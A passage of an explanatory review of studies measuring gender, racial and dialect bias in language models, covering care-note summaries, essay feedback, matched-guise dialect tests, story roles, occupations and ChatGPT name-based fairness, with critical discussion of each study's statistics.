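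In one of Rickman's example pairs, Gemma listed a man's "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" but gave the woman only "subsequent health complications". In another, an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was independent "despite her limitations". Rickman picked these pairs to illustrate the differences, so they do not show how often such contrasts occur.

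Gemma produced nearly all of the difference in diagnoses by omitting women's illnesses or describing them more vaguely, rather than by inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis missing from the portrait.

It is less clear that Gemma had learned a stereotype. The most frequent difference between its summaries was stylistic. It often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", but began a man's by describing him. No familiar stereotype predicts this. In a very short summary, such an opening leaves less room for diagnoses, which may partly explain why women's illnesses received less attention. However, the omissions resemble the documented tendency to take women's health complaints less seriously, and they could matter to a social worker whatever their cause.

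### The null result for Llama 3

For the health themes, the study was large enough to detect a difference. Even if clustering doubled the variance, the 95% confidence interval for Llama 3's ratio of physical health words, men to women, would run from about 0.96 to 1.03, below Gemma's ratio of 1.05. Llama 3's result also suggests that Rickman's tests do not always produce false positives.

The evidence is weaker for rare words, since a model would have to use them very unevenly for the difference to pass both tests. In Rickman's example, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. The difference was not statistically significant, but a single remark about a woman's unwise decisions could influence the person reading her file.

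Llama 3 also helped prepare the test by rewriting texts. Rickman discarded pairs in which it had changed the length of a sentence, so the study excludes some of the portraits in which Llama 3 changed more than the gender. This was necessary for a fair comparison between models, but it may have removed cases in which Llama 3 was most sensitive to gender.

The result also does not show that Llama 3 is free of gender bias in other tasks. Wan and Chang found that a Llama 3 model of the same size used more agentic language for men than for women in biographies, reviews and reference letters. A model has fewer opportunities to add a stereotype when it summarises a text than when it writes a letter.

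In August 2025, LSE said that more than half of England's local authorities used language models to support social workers, but that it was unclear which ones. The study therefore cannot show whether any council's software treats women and men differently. Gemma and Llama 3 were small models that could run on a single consumer graphics card, and both are now old. Because they gave opposite results, it is unsafe to assume how an untested model would behave. A council would need to repeat the test on its own system. Rickman has published the code and about 400 artificial case notes, on which both models gave results similar to those in the main test.

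### Feedback on student essays

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 real student essays. It examined the effects of gendered words about an essay's characters and, separately, of prompts that identified the author.

For the implicit cues, they swapped the gendered words in 300 essays with male words and 300 with female words, using a list of 192 word pairs to turn "he" into "she" or "woman" into "man". For the explicit cues, they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the author was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

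They converted each piece of feedback into an embedding of 3,072 numbers and measured the distance between groups as

distance = 1 − cos(θ)

where θ is the angle between two embeddings. They then ran a permutation test on the average distance.

| Model | Male words swapped | Female words swapped | John versus Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | not significant | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | not significant | 0.62 |
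| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | not significant | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | not significant | not significant |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | not significant | not significant |

The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations. Du and colleagues conclude that implicit gender bias persists in every model, though some have learned to ignore explicit cues.

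The implicit result may have a simpler explanation. Feedback often quotes or paraphrases an essay, so changing the essay's words also changes the feedback's words. For example, one group of essays discussed the "Seagoing Cowboys", which the swap changed to "Seagoing Cowgirls", and GPT-4o mini praised the writer's passion for the Seagoing Cowgirls. The embeddings would differ even if the model gave both students identical advice, because Du and colleagues did not remove the swapped words before embedding the feedback.

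The choice of essays may also explain why swapping the words had an effect in only one direction. If the essays with male words were more often about a male character or a cowboy, changing their gendered words would alter the topic more than it would in the essays with female words. A better test would use the same essays for swaps in both directions.

To measure ordinary variation, Du and colleagues sent 300 unaltered essays to each model a second time. Three of the six comparisons had p-values below 0.05, although nothing about gender had changed. In these false positives, the distances differed by only 0.0002 or 0.0003, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0107 for the swapped male words. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the main results, but the tests produce low p-values too easily.

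The explicit cues test more directly how a model treats a student, because the essay stays the same. But feedback that greets John or Emily by name would change the embedding, and the prompts combined a name, a pronoun and a type of school. The embedding distance alone cannot show whether the advice changed or which of these cues the model responded to.

Du and colleagues examined the wording of feedback from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. They took the texts from the most clearly separated clusters, which exaggerates typical differences. Feedback for Emily contained more exclamations and praise for enthusiasm, while John received more optional suggestions, such as "You could have used". On language that supports a student's independence, the feedback scored 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was not stated. A stereotype about girls does not easily explain the small gap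 between John and Emily, because Alex scored lowest. The warm tone towards Emily fits the pattern in messages to women, but the evidence that she received less useful advice is weak.

### Matched-guise tests of dialect

In the matched-guise technique, which sociolinguists developed to study attitudes to language, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (also called African American Vernacular English) and a translation of each into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

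The researchers put each version into a prompt such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x, the association with African American English is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log[P(x | African American version) / P(x | standard version)]

where the sum covers all n pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after one version and 0.001 after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The prompts never mention race.

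Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives that Americans in a series of studies had chosen to describe ethnic groups. They also asked the models about Black people explicitly.

| Source | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans in 1933, about African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans in 2012, about African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
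| GPT-4, explicit racial label | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-3.5, explicit racial label | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-3.5, African American English | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

The contrast between labels and dialect is the study's most important result. An auditor who tested only labels would have concluded that GPT-4 described Black people in flattering terms. Hofmann and colleagues argue that training with human feedback teaches models to hide racial prejudice without removing it. They found that the adjectives for the label were much more favourable in GPT-3.5, which had received such training, than in GPT-3, but the adjectives for the dialect did not differ significantly.

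The dialect also changed the models' decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials with no real evidence, they convicted these speakers in 68.7% of cases, compared with 62.1% for speakers of Standard American English.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden stereotypes are more negative than any recorded in people. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the dialects, because the human participants described a named ethnic group, whereas the models judged the writer of a tweet. The method also measures the ratio of an adjective's probabilities in the two dialects, not the words in a finished response. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.2 counts the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.002, so an adjective can top the list even if the model would hardly ever write it.

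Newer models show a similar pattern when they rate texts instead of completing sentences. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini score the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models tended to rate the African American versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gaps grew when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants.

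Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gaps further, which they describe as contrary to the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because the earlier study named a race and removed the dialect, whereas the later one named the dialect and kept the text. A developer may have trained a model to speak well of Black people without training it to judge their dialect fairly.

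### What fifteen sentence pairs can show

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a small scale with Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini. They wrote 15 pairs of sentences and, in one of eight tasks, asked each model to choose three adjectives for the writer from "brilliant", "intelligent", "smart", "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". The table shows the total favourable and unfavourable choices.

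| Model | Standard: favourable | Standard: unfavourable | African American: favourable | African American: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 21 | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 26 | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 32 | 3 | 26 | 10 |

All three models shifted in the same direction, and Haiku's shift was large, but the evidence for individual words is much weaker. Haiku chose "lazy" for 3 of the standard sentences and 10 of the African American ones. If dialect made no difference, each pair with a changed answer would be equally likely to change either way. The p-value is lowest if only seven pairs changed and all moved towards "lazy", which gives 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. If some pairs moved the other way, it could be as high as 0.09.

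The largest difference for any adjective was in Llama's use of "intelligent", which fell from 14 sentences to 6. The p-value for this drop could be no lower than 0.008. A Bonferroni correction for 18 comparisons (six adjectives in three models) requires 0.0028, so none of them could pass. The results for the adjectives also depend on each other, because a model that must choose three of the six has to add an unfavourable word whenever it drops a favourable one. A single test of the number of favourable words per sentence would use the data better.

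Each sentence also has a lot of influence in a small set. Three of the 15 pairs differ only in a dropped g, as in "figurin" for "figuring", a spelling that many Americans of all races use. Other pairs add slang or swearing. For example, "I am exhausted" becomes "I be tired as hell", and "fighting" becomes "throw hands". Only six pairs use "be" in the way typical of African American English.

Ullasci and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no significance tests. They also had a judge model score the bias in responses produced under different instructions. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between dialects for Haiku, partly because Haiku began to refuse, but widened it for Llama. A three-stage process, in which one agent criticises a draft and another revises it, produced the smallest gap for every model. The judge's scores may also depend on dialect, so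 people would need to check them before relying on this process.

### Models as text annotators

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label texts, for example as toxic or professional. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models at this task, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One experiment changed only the first name in short self-introductions. The other rewrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in African American English. The models answered yes or no to questions about each text or its writer.

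Some questions were the same in both experiments, so the results for names and dialect can be compared directly. The table shows the average change in the percentage of "yes" answers across the 19 models.

| Question | Black instead of White name | African American instead of Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
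| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |

The effects of names were small, and most were not significant in individual models. For example, models rated people with Black names as more aggressive in 18 of 19 cases, but the average difference was 1.2 percentage points and only one model's result was significant. Asian names made models more likely to call a person intelligent and less likely to call them confident or a leader, which matches a documented stereotype. Every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for a kind of discrimination that auditors often test for.

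Dialect had much larger effects than gender. All 19 models gave lower ratings for professional tone, education and hireability when the text was in African American English. Llama 4 Maverick was the most extreme, predicting prison for the writer in 22% of its answers about these versions and in none of its answers about the standard English versions.

Törnberg averaged the 50 rounds of answers for each text before running a paired test, so the repeats do not inflate the sample size. But he tested all 19 models on the same 35 pairs. Their agreement is good evidence that many models respond similarly to those texts, and much weaker evidence about African American English in general. He also gave the models the texts in mixed batches of ten. Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps when models received the dialects together, so the differences might be smaller if a model received one text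 at a time.

A model that labels "ain't" unprofessional may be correctly reflecting a convention of American workplaces, even though the convention is unfair to people who speak the dialect. A judgement about intelligence is a claim about the person, and nothing in the grammar supports it. The gap on the intelligence question is therefore better evidence of a stereotype, even though its average of 17.9 points was far smaller than the gap for professional tone. The difference was significant in 11 of the 19 models.

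### Race, register or class

These dialect effects are not necessarily effects of race. A model might call the writer lazy because it associates the dialect with Black people, with informal writing, or with poverty.

Some of the evidence points to race. In the study by Hofmann and colleagues, the models associated the dialect with "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid", which match old stereotypes of African Americans. They also associated it with singers, musicians and comedians, which a general prejudice against uneducated people would not obviously predict. Each of the eight linguistic features tested, including the use of "finna" for the immediate future, produced stereotyped associations on its own. Hofmann and colleagues also compared the effect with the models' reactions to other dialects and to other departures from standard English, and concluded that neither could adequately explain it.

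When Ullasci and colleagues asked for names for the writers, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone only for the African American sentences, so it clearly associated them with race. Llama 3.2 suggested names such as John and Jesse for both dialects, yet it still chose "intelligent" much less often for the African American versions. Its word choices may have depended more on register or class than on race, although asking for three names is a crude test of what a model associates with a text.

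Other results suggest that race is only part of the explanation. In Törnberg's experiments, Black names did not have effects similar to those of dialect, as they should have if dialect mattered only because it signalled race. Developers may have suppressed the response to names, as Törnberg believes, or the models may have been responding to the language itself. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect changed models' advice in ways that only partly matched the effects of names and labels. Kondapally and colleagues cite work by Bui and others in which models attached negative traits to speakers of German dialects, which the contrast between Black and White Americans cannot explain.

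*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested favoured standard English continuations even after text in African American English, and that grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly. This preference may annoy a user whose writing the model "corrects", but it does not attribute a trait to anyone.

A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing African American English with a White regional dialect that people consider equally informal and low in status, using the same facts in both. Any remaining difference would be stronger evidence of a racial stereotype. A third version in informal standard English would show the effect of register, and stating the writer's degree or occupation in half of the prompts would show how much the results depend on assumed class. The comparison would need many sentences from real speakers,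 because writers who insert dialect features from a list can easily use them more densely than any speaker does. Hofmann and colleagues found that denser dialect produced stronger stereotypes.

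## Who is given which role

In one story by PaLM 2, an older Google model, a software developer called John mentors a new employee called Priya. Priya is grateful, learns quickly and becomes "a valuable asset to the company". An analyst counting only descriptors would find nothing unfavourable about her and might score her above John, who receives no compliments, but would miss that she is the one being taught. Roles have to be recorded separately from descriptors because two characters can both be kind, clever and hard-working while one always has the authority and the other always needs help.

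### Coding roles

Occupation is the easiest role to code, because most texts state it. The analyst extracts each character's job and compares how often each group holds it, as Le Jeune and colleagues did when they found that models linked Jewish characters to finance. But a job description can leave rank unclear. "Works at a hospital" could mean a surgeon or a porter, so the analyst needs rules for such cases before reading the stories.

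It is harder to code a character's place in the story, such as whether they lead, help or need rescuing. The analyst defines each role, hides the names, and has at least two people code a sample independently to see whether they agree. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a qualitative study of four chatbots, coded which characters had plans and projects and which had feelings, relationships and duties to others. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, report that across 112 story prompts, the chatbots tended to give men ambitions and women emotions and caregiving. Such readings can find roles that word lists miss, but *Insidious by Design* describes its findings as suggestive, not definitive.

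The third kind of role is grammatical, meaning who acts and who is acted on. A parser finds the subject and object of each verb, and the analyst treats "Priya was mentored by John" the same way as "John mentored Priya". The subject of a verb can act but have little power, as with "obeys", so verb lexicons of power and agency record both for each verb. Power is which of the two people the verb places above the other, and agency is how far it presents the subject as in control.

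| Sentence | Who has more power | Subject's agency |
|---|---|---|
| John mentors Priya | John | high |
| Priya obeys John | John | low |
| Priya overrules John | Priya | high |
| Priya waits | neither | low |

The analyst averages these scores for each character and compares groups with a response-level test. A lexicon cannot settle every case, because the same verb can imply more or less power depending on who is involved. A doctor who helps a patient has more power than the patient, but an assistant who helps a manager has less power than the manager. Some words also leave the kind of role unclear. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) lists "patient" among the words that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often used for one ethnic group, and the analyst has to read the word in its sentence to tell whether it describes a calm person or a sick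 one.

In *Who is feared and who is protected?*, Dolunay and Arpalıklı (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra write 900 texts in five languages about migrants in everyday situations, half about women and half about men. Words for threat or suspicion appeared in 36.0% of the texts about men and 26.9% of those about women, a difference that remained significant after correction for testing ten word categories. This seems to match the stereotype of the dangerous male migrant, but the counts don't show whether a text presents the migrant as dangerous, in danger or wrongly suspected. Of 50 texts about a ticket dispute, an automatic check flagged 29 as explicitly rejecting the idea that the migrant was a threat.

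### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about a star student who mentors a struggling one. Every mentor has a name, but 30 stories leave the struggling student unnamed. The names belong to two groups.

| Group | Mentor | Struggling student | Odds of the lower role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 30/90 = 0.33 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 40/10 = 4 |

The odds ratio is 4/0.33 = 12, so group B's odds of the lower role are 12 times group A's. If all 170 characters were independent, the standard error of its logarithm would be

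√(1/90 + 1/30 + 1/10 + 1/40) ≈ 0.41

and the z-score would be about 6.0. However, the model chooses both names for the same story and may pick the second to contrast with the first, so the test should treat the story as the unit.

Suppose 40 of the 70 stories with two names have one character from each group, and the mentor belongs to group A in 36 of those 40. If group had no effect on role, either character would be equally likely to be the mentor, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 4 would be about 0.0000002. The test excludes stories in which both characters come from the same group, because they cannot show which group the model more often gives the lower role.

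This result applies only to the prompts used. If the 40 stories came from eight school subjects, the researcher could treat each subject as one unit. If Group A provided most of the mentors in all eight, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. This would be weaker evidence, but it would support a claim about school subjects in general.

### Stories that name no group

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*. Their prompts named no race or gender, so instead of comparing matched prompts, they varied the roles and recorded which groups the models assigned to them.

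The study covered 50 scenarios: 15 at school, 15 at work and 20 between partners, friends or siblings. Each scenario had a power-neutral and a power-laden version. For example, one power-neutral prompt asked for a story about "an American student who excels in science class", and its power-laden version asked for one about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". In late 2023, the researchers collected 1,000 responses to each of the 100 prompts from each of five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2), or 500,000 stories in all. Newer models have since replaced all five.

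A fine-tuned version of ChatGPT 3.5 extracted the characters' names and gendered words, with a precision of about 98% for each. Shieh and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "mother". They estimated race from first names, using the share of people with each name who identify with each group. These shares came mostly from Florida voter records. In these data, 88.0% of people named John identify as White, so each John counts as 0.88 of a White character and 0.12 of a character from other groups.

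In the power-neutral stories, White characters made up between 71.0% and 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the US population. Women were slightly over-represented overall. For the power-laden stories, the researchers calculated a subordination ratio:

R = P(group | subordinate role) / P(group | dominant role)

A ratio above 1 means the group makes up a larger share of the characters in the lower role. In the worked example, R is (40/70)/(10/100) = 5.7 for group B and (30/70)/(90/100) = 0.48 for group A. R is a ratio of shares, although Shieh and colleagues call it equivalent to an odds ratio. R is close to the odds ratio only when a group is rare in both roles. Dividing group B's R by group A's gives the odds ratio, which is 12 in this example.

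The results depended on the combination of race, gender and setting. The median ratio for Asian women across the five models was 0.45 at school, where they were more often the star student, but 3.75 at work. For Asian men it was 7.70 at school and 0.86 at work, which was not significantly different from 1. White women were mostly dominant at school and White men at work. The man was dominant in 66.4% of stories where one partner in a heterosexual couple supported the other financially.

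The table shows how often some common names appeared across all five models, with the dominant role first and the subordinate role second.

| Name | School | Work | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 / 5,939 | 6,822 / 5,193 | 12,072 / 7,563 |
| John | 5,239 / 3,005 | 9,659 / 2,872 | 17,565 / 4,013 |
| Maria | 364 / 13,580 | 333 / 4,087 | 1,561 / 2,439 |
| Juan | 12 / 2,213 | 0 / 186 | 115 / 965 |
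| Jamal | 40 / 211 | 1 / 154 | 10 / 36 |
| Priya | 52 / 21 | 0 / 490 | 0 / 10 |
| Ahmed | 0 / 134 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 36 |

Maria's odds of being given the lower role were about 69 times Sarah's at school, 16 times at work and 2.5 times in relationships. Each prompt produced 1,000 stories, and the significance tests treat every story as independent, but these differences are so large that no plausible correction would reduce them to noise.

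The most dramatic figures need more caution, because the direction of the disparity is clear but its size is not. Shieh and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 portrayed Latino boys as struggling students about 1,309 times as often as star students. This figure comes from a second measure, the median of the ratios calculated using only names above a minimum racial likelihood, for every minimum from 1% to 100%. Few names remain at the higher minimums. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, a short abstract of the same study, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues report that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. With only one star-student story, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 190 to 9,800 even if all the stories were independent.

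The second measure's direction was also consistent. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters appeared more often in the lower role in 104 of 120 combinations of group, gender, setting and model, compared with only 1 of 30 for White characters.

### What the prompt and the names add

The wording of the prompts may also explain part of this pattern. In Shieh and colleagues' printed examples, "American" describes only the dominant character, as when an American doctor treats a patient or an American developer mentors a new employee. This could lead a model to make the other character foreign. PaLM 2's Priya is Indian and has to adjust to American work culture, and Claude's Maria has recently moved from Mexico. Moving the word to the setting, as in "a star student at an American school", would test this explanation.

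The models may treat "American" as a reason to choose a White name, but that can't fully explain the results. Jamal is a distinctively Black American name, not a foreign one, yet in work settings it appeared 154 times in the lower role and once in the dominant role. Treating "American" this way would also be a stereotype about who counts as American.

Inferring race from first names can understate how White the characters seem, since even a model that named every character John would score only 88% White. It can also miss characters whose first names don't indicate their race, such as Dale, a Native American who makes dreamcatchers in a ChatGPT 4 story. Shieh and colleagues found almost no names strongly associated with Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, which may reflect a scarcity of distinctive first names as well as the models' omission of these groups. Their data for Middle Eastern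 and Pacific Islander names came from Wikipedia entries sorted by country, and country is only a rough guide to race.

As with sentence classifiers, uneven errors are the main risk. If a model gives successful Black characters common names and gives distinctively Black names to those who need help, a count based on names will miss many Black mentors and exaggerate the gap. This matters less when studying readers' impressions, since a reader who sees Jamal only as a client gets the same impression whether or not the mentors with common names are Black.

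The researchers also read samples of the stories and described a "white savior" pattern, in which a White character rescues someone from another group. One of their examples is a mentor called Charlie, a name that is only 31% White in their data. Stories that state the identity of the person in need are better evidence for the pattern. For example, 12 of the 13 portrayals of Inuit people were of sick patients.

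Dolunay and Arpalıklı cite a 2026 study by Nguyen and others, including two members of the original team, that found similar under-representation and subordinate portrayals of non-Western nationalities. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to the names used for American racial groups.

### More women, in the same order

Name counts alone would have been misleading in Shieh and colleagues' school stories, because they don't show which roles the characters received. Maria appeared 13,944 times in the power-laden versions and John only 8,244 times, which could make Latina students seem well represented. Representation (how often a group appears at all) is separate from association (whether its members receive different roles from other people), so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

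Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found this combination in stories about work. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a character in each of 106 occupations. They collected 75 responses per occupation from each model and inferred each character's gender from the name. The inferred gender matched human labels in 98.77% of a sample of 3,000 stories, though this method cannot identify nonbinary characters.

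Women were heavily over-represented. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. In every model, the median occupation had fewer than 20% men, compared with 47.3% in US labour statistics. Yet the models still ranked the occupations in a largely stereotyped order. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

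A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.74 against people's ratings of how masculine each occupation seems, and between 0.34 and 0.66 against labour statistics.

An invented case shows how both findings can hold. Suppose people expect 90% of nurses, 40% of lawyers and 10% of mechanics to be women, and a model multiplies the odds of a female character by six in every occupation. The shares become 98%, 80% and 40%. Women are now over-represented in all three, but the order is unchanged, and a nurse's odds of being a woman are still 81 times a mechanic's. A logistic regression can separate the two effects:

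log(odds of a woman) = a + b × stereotype rating + occupation effect

Here the rating is centred on zero and rises as an occupation seems more feminine. The value of *a* measures representation, and *b* measures association. The researcher has to choose a benchmark for judging *a*, such as an equal split or the actual workforce. Tests of *b* should treat the 106 occupations as the units of analysis, not the thousands of stories.

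Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than real employment. All ten models had a higher tau for the ratings than for the labour statistics, but the difference was as small as 0.03 for GPT-4o, and the researchers report no test of it. They also matched several occupations, such as writer and author, to a single category in the labour statistics. These coarser data can lower every model's measured agreement with the statistics, so the ten results are not independent evidence for the conclusion.

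The cause of the over-representation is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues suspect training with human feedback, because GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, made 82.0% of its characters male. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and older than GPT-4o, so comparing one model before and after that training would be a better test.

Models rarely write female characters in stories about talking animals, and this includes GPT-4o, which over-represented women among workers. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) analysed 23,800 of these stories, and only 2.2% had a female animal character, compared with about 41% with a male one. The rest used "it" or avoided gender. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), the six models included GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and none made more than 4% of the animals female.

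### Gender attribution across models

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) tested whether newer models tend to favour the same gender. Bolzoni and Capraro gave ten models from nine companies 40 short phrases in the style of a young child, such as one about a doll and one about a Superman figure. For each phrase, they asked each model ten times to imagine a writer and give a name, age and gender.

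The study measured how often the answers departed from the stereotype, separately for feminine and masculine phrases. Converting its figures into the percentage of writers who were girls, counting each nonbinary writer as half, separates representation (how often the writers were girls overall) from association (how much that percentage differed between feminine and masculine phrases).

| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases | Average | Gap |
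|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 84.2 | 19.8 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.5 | 8.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.5 | 27.5 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9 | 1.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 84.2 | 39.1 | 61.7 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2 | 9.3 | 49.8 | 80.9 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 84.0 | 13.5 | 48.8 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 68.5 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 75.0 |
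| Claude Fable 5 | 88.5 | 12.0 | 50.3 | 76.5 |

The results on representation disagree with those of Chen and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 leaned significantly towards girls, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen leaned significantly towards boys, and the other five showed no significant difference. Bolzoni and Capraro did not correct for testing ten models. With a Bonferroni correction, only the results for Mistral and Gemini would remain significant. Those two lean in opposite directions, which is enough to show that the models have no common tendency.

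The two studies agree on association. Every model attributed feminine phrases to girls far more often than it did masculine phrases. Three of the 20 phrases in each set stated the writer's gender, which inflates the gaps, but even without them the smallest gap, Mistral's, would be at least 35 points.

The tasks differ too much for the newer results to overturn the older ones. A phrase about a doll is evidence about a child's gender, so "girl" may be a sensible guess. An occupation such as lawyer gives much less reason to choose either gender. These two studies don't show whether the models released in 2026 would still fill most occupations with women.

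## Real conversations and human readers

Most of the experiments described so far used prompts that researchers wrote. Such prompts can reveal differences between groups, but not how often those differences occur in ordinary use or whether they affect anyone. OpenAI has measured their frequency in real ChatGPT conversations, and other researchers have tested how professors, students and survey participants respond to gendered wording.

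### Real prompts with different names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT responds differently to users with different names. The name belongs to the person asking, so this study is closer to the experiments with persuasive messages than to those with letters. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats, usually because it had stored the name in its memory.

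The OpenAI researchers took the first message of each real conversation and had a model answer it several times, changing only the user's stored name. In one example from a public dataset, a user asked for "5 simple projects for ece". When the user's name was Anthony, ChatGPT took "ece" to mean electrical and computer engineering 95% of the time. When it was Ashley, ChatGPT suggested projects in early childhood education about half the time.

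The researchers used a judge model, GPT-4o, to help sort real prompts into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as employment, education and entertainment. About two thirds of the roughly one million prompts they then classified did not fit any of these tasks. They compared women's names with men's, and White names with Asian, Black and Hispanic ones, in six OpenAI models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

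For each comparison, the judge read the prompt and two responses without knowing which name had produced which. It then decided whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. The study's measure is

net rate = P(harmful stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype)

In the "ece" example, Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering in about 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of pairs, and the reverse happens in about 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. If the judge labelled every such pair as a stereotype in either direction, the net rate would be about 45%. If the name made no difference, the two probabilities would be equal and the net rate would be zero, however often ChatGPT confused the two subjects. Random variation therefore does not inflate this measure on average, although it does inflate a sum of absolute differences.

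### How often the judge found harmful stereotypes

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) puts the overall rate at around 0.1%. Rates were highest for open-ended writing, especially story requests. According to the longer version of the paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate for stories was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

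An average of 0.1% could mean that nearly all prompts produce a tiny difference, or that one prompt in 450 behaves like the "ece" example and the rest produce none. The breakdown by task suggests that stereotypes are concentrated in some kinds of request, but it does not show how they are distributed within a task.

Detecting such a low rate also takes a lot of data. Suppose the judge labels 2% of pairs as stereotypes, half in each direction, when names have no effect. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error of the net rate is about √(0.02/100,000), or 0.045 percentage points. A true net rate of 0.1% would give a z-score of only about 2.2.

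The result is much lower than the earlier experiments might suggest, but it does not contradict them. Many real requests, such as help with a maths problem, give a model little reason to describe anyone, and the instructions told the judge to ignore minor differences. In the invented audit, "supportive" appeared twice as often in the women's profiles, yet a judge comparing a single pair would probably see two complimentary profiles and no harmful stereotype. The rate therefore measures how often two responses differ in a way that seems harmful by itself, and could miss small differences in wording that only show up across thousands of responses.

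Eloundou and colleagues looked for such patterns separately, using GPT-4o to propose differences between the two groups' responses and then to check which response in each pair had more of each quality. For GPT-4o mini, responses to women used more general, layman-friendly language in 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Responses to men tended to be slightly more technical. These results are less reliable than the stereotype rates, because GPT-4o's ratings of qualities such as simple language correlated only weakly with people's ratings.

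The judge found no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's responses, including their accuracy and clarity. In stories, women's names led to more female main characters, which some users may welcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that men's names led to slightly darker stories on average.

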